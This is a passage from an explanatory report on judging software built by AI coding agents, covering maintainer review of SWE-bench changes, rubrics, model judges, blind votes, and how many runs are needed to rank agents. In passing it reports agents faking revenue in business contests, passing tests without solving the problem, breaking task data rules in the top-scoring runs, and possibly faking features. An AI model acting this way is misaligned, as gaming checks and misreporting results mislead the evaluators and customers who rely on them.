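All 15 changes failed, but only four had passed the tests, which is too few to be conclusive. If projects could accept 40% of the changes that pass, they would still reject four in a row 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Only one of the four had a fault in its main function, so a customer who never looks at the code might have accepted the other three.

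METR also cautions that both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards for tests and documentation. It says the repair times are very rough and that a better harness or prompt might close much of the gap. The researchers excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with better-placed judges. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Most of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change, as they would with a real contribution, and weren't told whether a person or an AI had written it.

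The changes under review also included 47 that people had written and the projects had already accepted. When the projects' own maintainers reviewed these, they accepted only 68%. The researchers therefore measured the agents against 68% rather than 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even by this more generous standard, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the gap was 35 points without the adjustment. The maintainers also checked a small sample of failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

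The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. Some changes passed the tests without solving the problem, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted isn't only a matter of taste. The mix of reasons varied by model. The maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's rejected changes failed on code quality alone. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

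METR warns against treating these results as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. Acceptance rates seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but the researchers consider that evidence weak. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap remains in late 2026.

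Both studies covered changes to existing software, so their acceptance rates don't carry over to whole applications. But experimenters can copy the idea of including human work among the products being judged. If the judges also score a tool library built by a competent programmer, and don't know which one it is, that score will show how harshly they grade.

### Points can hide a fatal fault

Human judges agree more often when they use a rubric. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared pairs of web applications and decided which was better or whether they were equal. They agreed on 65% of 100 pairs without a rubric, and on 92% of a set of 50 with a rubric of yes-or-no checks. When ties were left out, they already agreed 91% of the time without the rubric, so the rubric mostly helped them agree on when two products were equally good.

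But adding up points treats a fault that ruins the product like any other fault. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking some criteria as mandatory before the agents start. These cover what a user can't do without, such as saved changes surviving a reload. An application succeeds only if it runs, meets every mandatory criterion, and meets at least 80% of all the criteria for each core task.

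Five models had an average task score of 87.7%, but only 51.5% of their applications succeeded. On a separate set of problems, about a third of the failed applications had average task scores of 90% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task score and ranked third on success, but the top three success rates were within two points, so their order means little. A model did the grading in this benchmark, but a person with a rubric could apply the same rule.

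### Can a model do the judging?

Thorough human checking is slow. The applications that Tran and colleagues gave to human reviewers had an average of 78 steps to try, so at a minute per step, one review would take well over an hour. Testing with a model is usually cheaper, but it can still be expensive. Tran and colleagues' browser agent cost $1.48 per test, or about $14 per application, which was more than it cost to build one with the leading model. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that did a similar job in nine minutes for $0.26.

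Several groups have measured how often such judges agree with people. Some checked individual verdicts, such as whether a form saves its data. In *TeleGen* (2026), for example, a person rechecked 60 verdicts without seeing the agent's answers. Others checked judgments about which of two applications was better. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared its automatic scores with human votes on 197 pairs, after other reviewers had checked and corrected the votes.

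| Study | Judge | Question | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | Agent operating 49 applications | Does this check pass? | 92% | Not given |
| Tran and colleagues | Agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Does this step work? | 86% | 89% to 94% |
| Tran and colleagues | The same agent running on GPT-5.2 | Does this step work? | 36% | 89% to 94% |
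| *TeleGen* | Agent operating the application | Did this task succeed? | 90% | Only one reviewer |
| Li and colleagues | Best model, given code and screenshots | Which is better, or are they equal? | 70% | 85% |
| Li and colleagues | Agent operating both applications | Which is better, or are they equal? | 61% | 85% |
| Liu and colleagues | Agent explores, models score | Which is better? | 85% | Not given |

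These results support using an operating agent for routine checks if someone first compares its judgments with those of human judges. When the browser agent ran on GPT-5.2, it agreed with people less often than chance. The judges in *WebDevJudge* ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

Agreement also falls when two products are close in quality, which is when an experimenter most needs a reliable judge. Liu and colleagues found 74% agreement on the 65 pairs with the closest scores and 98% on the 50 furthest apart. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that on disputed items, a model can match the majority verdict better than the human raters match each other. That doesn't make the model a better judge than a person, because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out in a majority verdict.

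An average score can be nearly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. In the *TeleGen* check, the person overturned 2 of 30 passes and 4 of 30 failures. Applying those error rates to all 647 verdicts would lower the success rate only from 76% to 74%, because most of the mistakes cancel out. But someone choosing a single product needs the verdict on that product to be right. In *LH-Bench* (2026), an expert made 135 blind comparisons of user interfaces. On individual runs, the expert and the model judges agreed barely more often than by chance, but they found the same main division between stronger and weaker agents.

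A judge's mistakes depend on whether it reads the code or operates the product. Li and colleagues prepared 502 checks of whether a web page had a particular working feature. GPT-4.1, which read only the code, recognised 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it approved didn't work. An agent that operated the pages recognised only 70% of the working features, partly because it got stuck, but just 18% of its approvals were wrong. Both judges were right 75% of the time. A model that reads code is therefore likely to approve features that look complete but don't work, while an agent that operates the product may reject working features because it can't navigate to them.

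Screenshots alone are worse evidence than screenshots with code. When GPT-4.1 compared applications, it agreed with people 70% of the time if given both, but 61% of the time if given only screenshots. Screenshots are more useful for judging looks. In *Vision2Web* (2026), a model's ranking of designs had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's rankings, compared with 0.78 between people's own rankings.

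The choice between these methods can reverse a ranking. When Bian and colleagues had an agent operate the products, the app-building service Lovable scored 0.74 and its rival Bolt 0.54. When a model read the code instead, Bolt led 0.69 to 0.58. Bolt was also slightly ahead on appearance.

Agents that judge a product by operating it need a list of things to check. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web applications and told agents only to explore and report anything wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 found 73% of the faults when run in Claude Code. It found 42% in a simple harness, and five other models found 6% to 27% in the same harness.

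The agents usually reached the right screen but often didn't trigger the fault or recognise it. One converted 421 into Roman numerals, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter "works normally". Another created an item, saw that the window stayed open, and assumed that this was for creating several at once. A human tester might assume the same, but a written check that the window closes would show that this was a fault.

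Scores from different model judges also aren't directly comparable. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, 130 of 136 pairs of models kept their order, but the average usability score rose from 60 to 76 for the same applications.

### Blind votes favour polish

In a blind comparison, a voter tries two products built from the same brief, without knowing which agent made which, and chooses one. Voters shouldn't see each other's choices, which could sway their own. *UI-Bench* (2025), which has expert designers compare products, cites an experiment in which one early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25%. The experimenter should also vary which product comes first. Model judges certainly need this precaution, since GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 17% of pairs when Li and colleagues swapped the order.

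The larger problem is that voters see the design immediately but may never encounter a serious fault. Human voters disagreed with the scores on only one of the 50 pairs that *WebCraftBench* scored furthest apart. In that pair, the voter chose a polished game, which crashed when play began, over a plainer one that worked. One vote doesn't show how common this is, and the voter may not have reached the crash.

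But looks are a poor guide to how well an application works. Across individual applications in that benchmark, scores for looks and usability had a correlation of only 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 17 models for looks and sixth for usability. An agent given a prompt about design could therefore win votes without making a more useful product.

Casual votes are also less consistent than expert ones. For *WebDevJudge*, two experts re-examined 100 votes from a public comparison site. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original voters 77% of the time and with each other 91% of the time. Experimenters can improve the vote by giving people a task to do before they vote. For the tool library, each voter could lend three tools, take one back, restart the application and find out who still has the other two. Separate questions about looks and usefulness would show which of the two decided the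 vote.

Real use is the best evidence that somebody wants a product, and outsiders often find faults that no tester considered, as they did with Carlini's compiler. But the business contests showed that usage also depends on publicity and that agents can fake revenue. So real use is a good final check on a promising product but a poor way to rank several new ones.

### First try, then repair, then quality

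Judges should first record what works in the product exactly as the agent delivered it, then how much repair it needs, and only then how good it is. If a judge fixes the start command before scoring, nobody can tell afterwards whether the product would have worked without help. If the rules forbid all repairs, a product that fails because of one wrong setting gets the same zero as one whose features were never built. A judge who begins with the design may be more forgiving of faults found later.

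During the repair stage, the experimenter should keep an untouched copy of each product, set the same time limit for every product, and have the same person or agent do all the repairs. The record should include the time spent on diagnosis as well as repair, because finding a fault may take more effort than fixing it. Wang and colleagues gave the 69 faults that the best agent had found to the same model to repair, and it fixed 67.

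Two hypothetical programs for lending tools show how much the method and order of judging can matter. Toolshed has photographs, reservations and an attractive front page, but it loses all its loan records when the computer restarts. Borrowbook is a plain list with few extras, but everything in it works.

The first method is a rubric with 20 items worth one point each. Five items come from the brief, including keeping data after a restart, and the other 15 cover design and extra features. Toolshed gets 4 points for the items in the brief and 13 for the rest, while Borrowbook gets 5 and 9. The second method is a blind vote by ten people who have two minutes with each product. The third requires all five items from the brief to work.

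| Method | Toolshed | Borrowbook | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, 20 equal points | 17 | 14 | Toolshed |
| Blind vote after two minutes | 8 votes | 2 votes | Toolshed |
| Everything in the brief must work | Fails | Passes | Borrowbook |

As delivered, Borrowbook is clearly better for the volunteer, because a lending system that loses its loan records is useless. Making it mandatory for a product to keep its data after a restart is simpler than changing the rubric's weights. That item would have to be worth more than four points for Borrowbook to win, and another fatal fault might need a different weight.

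Suppose a programmer needs only 15 minutes to make Toolshed save its loans. Toolshed then does everything in the brief and is probably the better product. A volunteer who knows a programmer might reasonably choose it, but one who doesn't should take Borrowbook. Readers can make that choice only if the judges publish the first-try result and the repair time separately.

### A judging sheet

The sheet below follows the six steps of usability. Most experiments should require the first three steps and can use the rest to compare the products that pass them. The test for later changes is adapted from *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a series of requests for the same application. After each follow-up request, it tested the new feature, its connection to an earlier one, and something the agent had built before. The connections consistently scored lowest, so a judge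 should check them as well as the new feature.

| Stage | Check | What the judge does | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First try | 1. It starts | Follow the delivered instructions, without fixing anything | Yes or no, and any error message |
| First try | 2. Its main function works | Do everything the brief requires and confirm each result on another screen | Which actions worked |
| First try | 3. A stranger can install or reach it | Give it to somebody new, on a clean computer | Yes or no, and minutes taken |
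| First try | 4. It survives ordinary and hostile use | Restart it, enter bad data, use two windows at once, and try to open private records without permission | Each fault and how serious it is |
| Repair | Faults from checks 1 to 4 | Allow up to 30 minutes on a copy, then repeat the failed checks | Minutes, prompts and remaining faults |
| Quality | 5. Somebody can change it later | Have an expert review the code, then request one small feature that uses an existing one | Minutes, and anything that broke |
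| Quality | 6. Somebody wants it | Have intended users do a real job in each product and vote blind, then ask again a week later | Votes, reasons, and who still uses it |

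## Can a few runs show which agent is better?

Careful judging shows how good one product is, but the agent that built it may do better or worse the next time it gets the same brief. A few runs are enough to reveal a very large difference between two agents, but not to reliably rank agents of similar ability.

The best evidence on how much whole applications vary comes from Achint Mehta, who had agents build the same application 90 times (*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, July 2026).

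### Ninety runs of one specification

The product was a board for retrospectives, the meetings in which a team discusses how its recent work went. Users sign in with a name, write cards, drag them between columns and comment on them, and everyone else sees the changes immediately. Every agent received the same detailed specification. Claude Opus 4.7 did 48 of the runs, Opus 4.6 did 27 and Sonnet 4.6 did 10. Gemini models did three and Qwen models did two.

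One evaluator graded every product on 14 criteria. Two covered getting the application to run, first on an ordinary computer and then in Docker, which runs software in containers. Six covered the home page, creating boards, signing in, writing cards, moving them and commenting. Three covered whether new cards, card moves and new comments appeared immediately for other users. The last three covered keeping data after a restart, exporting it to a file and providing documentation.

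A criterion earned 3 points if it worked at the first attempt. If it failed, the evaluator described the symptom to the agent without suggesting a fix. The criterion earned 2 points if one such prompt was enough, and 1 point if the fault persisted after repeated prompts. The maximum score was 42.

The three Claude models were almost level, with averages of 41.3 for Opus 4.7, 41.0 for Sonnet 4.6 and 40.7 for Opus 4.6. Their runs cost between about $1 and $8 each, and the more expensive runs didn't score higher. The two Qwen products scored 37 and 24.

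An agent that breaks a feature and then repairs it loses only one point out of 42 in these totals, so Mehta also counted the runs in which everything worked the first time. The main experiment used Opus 4.7 at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the lower level ("High"), 5 of 18 products were perfect on the first try, compared with 16 of 18 at the higher level ("xHigh"). The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8, but the number of corrective prompts the evaluator had to send fell from 16 to 3. The extra effort raised the median cost by 9% to 29%.

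Mehta also tested three additions: a tool that let the agent use its own product in a browser, a long prompt with instructions to make the design attractive, and a one-paragraph version of that prompt. Each combination in the table had six runs.

| Addition | Perfect first try, High | Perfect first try, xHigh | Median cost, High | Median cost, xHigh | Looks, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 | 3.0 |
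| Testing tool | 3 | 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 | 3.0 |
| Long design prompt | 0 | 4 | $4.28 | $5.17 | 4.8 |
| Short design prompt | 1 | 1 | $4.14 | $4.73 | 5.0 |

The figures 5 of 18 and 16 of 18 leave out the last row, which Mehta added several weeks later as a separate test. Including it changes them to 6 of 24 and 17 of 24. More effort still helped a great deal overall, but it did not change first-try success with the short design prompt.

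The testing tool raised the median cost by 42% at the lower effort level and 68% at the higher one, without improving the scores. Most of the extra money went on rereading a conversation that the tool had filled with screenshots. The tool was also poorly suited to catching the most common failure by far, which was Docker not working at the first attempt. This happened in 40 of the 90 runs, often because a database component wouldn't compile in a small container. Looking at the running page can't reveal that fault, but a simple check that the container builds and starts could have.

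The design prompts made the products look much better but not work better, and may have made them less likely to succeed on the first try. Opus 4.7 produced 17 perfect products in 24 runs without a design prompt and 6 in 24 with one. In one run, the agent traced two faults, including broken dragging, to a decorative blur it had added.

The study covers only one application, a single evaluator graded how well the products worked, and Mehta didn't assign the conditions at random. The evaluator checked the products on Windows, but some agents may have built them in a Linux-like environment, which may explain some of the start-up failures. The models are older than the best ones of late 2026. The rates in the table may be wrong for another product or a newer model, but they are realistic enough to show what a smaller experiment would have found.

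### What would one run each have shown?

Suppose Mehta had run Opus 4.7 once at each effort level, and the true first-try success rates were 28% (5/18) at the lower level and 89% (16/18) at the higher one. The higher level would have won if it succeeded and the lower one failed, which has a probability of 0.89 × 0.72, or 64%. The two runs would have tied 33% of the time and wrongly favored the lower level 3% of the time.

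Smaller differences are much harder to detect. At the lower effort level, Sonnet 4.6 produced 3 perfect products in 8 runs (38%), compared with 28% for Opus 4.7. The next table uses these as the true rates.

| True success rates | Runs per agent | Better agent ahead | Tie | Worse agent ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% and 89% | 1 | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| 28% and 89% | 3 | 91% | 7% | 1% |
| 28% and 38% | 1 | 27% | 56% | 17% |
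| 28% and 38% | 3 | 43% | 33% | 24% |

With three runs each, the better of two similar agents comes out ahead less than half the time. We don't know that Sonnet is better than Opus at the same effort level. Sonnet succeeded in 3 of 8 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76% (a 95% interval). Opus succeeded in 5 of 18, and its range of 10% to 53% falls entirely within Sonnet's. At the other effort level, Opus succeeded in 16 of 18 runs, and that range, 65% to 99%, doesn't overlap with its range at the first level.

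A short perfect record is also weak evidence of a high success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 37% has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.37³), so three successes in three runs rule out only rates below about 37%, by the usual 95% standard. Six successes in six runs would rule out rates below about 61%.

### Why do identical runs differ?

A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from 60,000 attempts at the bug-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Three models were tested in two harnesses at two levels of randomness, with ten runs of all 500 tasks for each combination. The same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

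In one pair of attempts, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One attempt then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder, found the right place and succeeded. Both ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness but doesn't do so completely, partly because of rounding errors and the way servers group requests. Mehta notes that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 don't allow changes to the default temperature, so experimenters often can't use this setting.

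An average over many tasks can be steady even when the individual results aren't. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on the same set of scenarios. The standard deviation of its overall score was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of 32 individual tests, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A benchmark's small margin of error therefore doesn't mean that a customer who asks for one product will get a predictable result.

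Runs have more chances to diverge on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a different benchmark from SaaSBench, tests how well agents operate existing business software. It found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications. On one expense-claim task, Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen couldn't reproduce it. Running each agent once might have shown a tie or a large gap.

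Grading can also add variation. *AgentSWE* rescored the same finished agents on five benchmarks and found standard deviations of 4.5 to 20.8 points. Those products were agents, which behave differently each time they run. An ordinary web application's scores should vary much less under fixed tests, but they could vary more if a model does the judging. Scoring one product several times would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

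### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs depends mostly on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. For two success rates *p* and *q*, a standard approximation is:

runs per agent = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

With this many runs, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the agents are equally good. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

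| True success rates | Runs per agent | Cost for both agents at $3.60 per run | Cost for both agents at $100 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% and 89% | 7 | $50 | $1,400 |
| 30% and 70% | 21 | $151 | $4,200 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 | $684 | $19,000 |
| 28% and 38% | About 360 | $2,600 | $72,000 |

The formula underestimates the runs needed when samples are very small, so a dozen runs per agent would be safer in the first row. The $3.60 is the median cost of a run by the leading models in Mehta's study. At that price, an experimenter can afford to compare fairly similar agents on one small application, although someone must still judge more than 700 products. For a project like Carlini's $20,000 compiler, the same comparison would cost over $14 million.

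In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, then scored each result on a million flights the agents hadn't seen. They tested three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same combination than the average scores did between combinations.

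The researchers then calculated that if they had compared two harnesses on the same model using only three runs of each, the weaker harness would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each to identify the better harness reliably. These figures come from one short machine-learning task with a finely graded score, so they don't carry over to whole applications. But like the calculation above, they show that three runs are far too few to tell similar agents apart.

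The ranking of harnesses also depended on the model. OpenCode had the highest average with one model, and a harness called pi had the highest with the other. Even dozens of runs with one model would therefore show only which harness was better with that model. The researchers noticed this reversal after seeing the data and recommend testing it again.

A benchmark with many tasks needs fewer repetitions, because each repetition averages over all the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 repetitions per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each repetition covers 500 tasks, so 9 repetitions require 4,500 attempts per agent.

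Nukrai and colleagues repeated their web-application benchmark three times for several models. The scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each varied by about 0.025 between repetitions, so the 0.001 gap between the two models doesn't show which is better. Gaps of 0.05 or more between groups of models are more credible.

### How hidden retries mislead

An agent that succeeds 28% of the time, the rate in Mehta's study, has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.72⁵). Its owner could publish that success without mentioning the failures.

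One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. A report could accurately give any of these figures as the agent's success rate, so the rate means little without the number of attempts and the rule for counting them.

Testing many agents once each has a similar effect. If seven identical agents each have a 28% chance of success, there is about a 27% chance that exactly one succeeds and looks like the clear winner. This is another reason to distrust the standings of the $100 race, where seven agents had roughly one full attempt each.

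Retrying is still a reasonable way for a customer to get one good product. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best of three attempts reliably improved the result, even though three attempts were too few to rank the agents. Ranking is harder because it requires estimating how the agents would do in future runs, not just comparing finished products.

However, the highest score may come from a run that broke the rules. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules on using data, for example by training on records reserved for checking its work. They included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting rule-breaking attempts before comparing the rest. The same advice applies to applications, where the most impressive of five products may be the one that copied existing code or faked a feature.

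### More runs or more briefs?

Mehta's 90 runs provide a lot of evidence about one retrospective board but much less about the tool library. If one database component caused many of the Docker failures, a product that doesn't need that component might have far fewer. We couldn't find this out by running the same specification another 90 times.

In a comparison of two agents, chance enters in two ways. The agents may have good or bad luck in particular runs, and the brief may happen to suit one of them. More runs reduce the first kind of error, but only more briefs reduce the second. If the same agents attempt every brief equally often, the typical error in the measured difference is:

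√(*B*² ÷ number of briefs + *R*² ÷ runs per agent)

Here *B* is how much the true difference between the agents varies from brief to brief, and *R* is how much luck affects the difference between one run of each. Suppose *B* is 20 percentage points and *R* is 63, which is realistic when each run either succeeds or fails.

| Design | Runs per agent | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 brief, 20 runs each | 20 | 24 points |
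| 5 briefs, 4 runs each | 20 | 17 points |
| 20 briefs, 1 run each | 20 | 15 points |
| 1 brief, 100 runs each | 100 | 21 points |

In this example, we learn more about the agents' general ability from 20 briefs attempted once each than from 100 attempts at one brief. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern on a large multiple-choice exam, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variation. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls mostly to ask more questions. The advantage of more tasks is probably smaller for applications, because luck matters more in a long build than in a multiple-choice answer.

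For the same number of runs, an experimenter who can still write new briefs will do at least as well by using new ones as by repeating old ones. Wang (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks, randomness in the models' answers usually caused more error than the choice of questions when comparing two models, so averaging repeated answers helped a lot. But Wang was mostly asking what to do after using every question in a benchmark, when repetition is the only way left to reduce the error.

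Each new brief, though, needs its own tests or rubric, which may take days to write, while another run of an old brief may cost a few dollars. An experimenter who runs every brief only once also can't tell a reliable agent from a lucky one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) sensibly suggests reserving part of the budget for repeated runs and deciding in advance which tasks to repeat. For whole applications, each agent might attempt ten briefs once, then attempt three of them four more times.

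### Why agents should get the same briefs

Giving both agents the same briefs keeps an easier task from deciding the result, and it also lets the experimenter compare them one brief at a time. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 30 briefs once:

| | Agent B succeeds | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds | 12 | 9 |
| Agent A fails | 1 | 8 |

Agent A succeeds on 21 briefs and Agent B on 13. The 20 briefs on which they had the same result don't show which is better. Of the other ten, A alone succeeded on nine and B alone on one. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. If they had reached the same totals on different briefs, a gap that large would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

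The gain can be larger when the experimenter also repeats the runs. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest difference that a comparison can detect if it ignores the pairing is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs of one brief shouldn't count as separate briefs, because they share its peculiarities. The experimenter should average each agent's runs of a brief, then compare the agents across briefs. The experimenter should also check whether the result depends on one brief. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. Its lead on one of those tasks was 0.300, and the overall lead would have been smaller without it.

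The agents should also work during the same period, in a random order. The companies that host models can change the software behind them without notice, so if one agent ran in March and the other in April, such a change could look like a difference in ability. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that the number of tasks required depends on how the evaluator defines the decision.

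### Why run one-off tests at all?

Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this criticism and write that open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models". Their App Store experiment tested only one agent, so it could not compare agents.

They still think such tests are worth running, mostly for the early warning. Something an agent can do once, at high cost and with ideal preparation, may soon be cheap and common. A warning gives policymakers and companies some time to prepare, as Apple had when the team told it about automated app submissions.

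One-off tests are also quicker to set up because the team doesn't have to write a large collection of tasks first. It planned a new experiment every one or two months. Researchers may also find problems in the logs that nobody had thought to test for, such as the invented phone number, and can then design a benchmark to measure how common they are.

A single success is stronger evidence when it was less likely beforehand. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Carlini's compiler was similarly persuasive because luck alone was very unlikely to produce a compiler that could build Linux. Another working habit tracker is almost no evidence that an agent is better, because many agents can already build one.

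A few runs can also reveal differences too large to be explained by chance. In an early part of the flight-delay study, three runs with pi cost between $0.05 and $0.11 each at list prices, while three with Claude Code on the same model cost between $1.21 and $2.95 each. Claude Code was getting almost none of the discount for reread text, although it received the discount normally with another version of the model.
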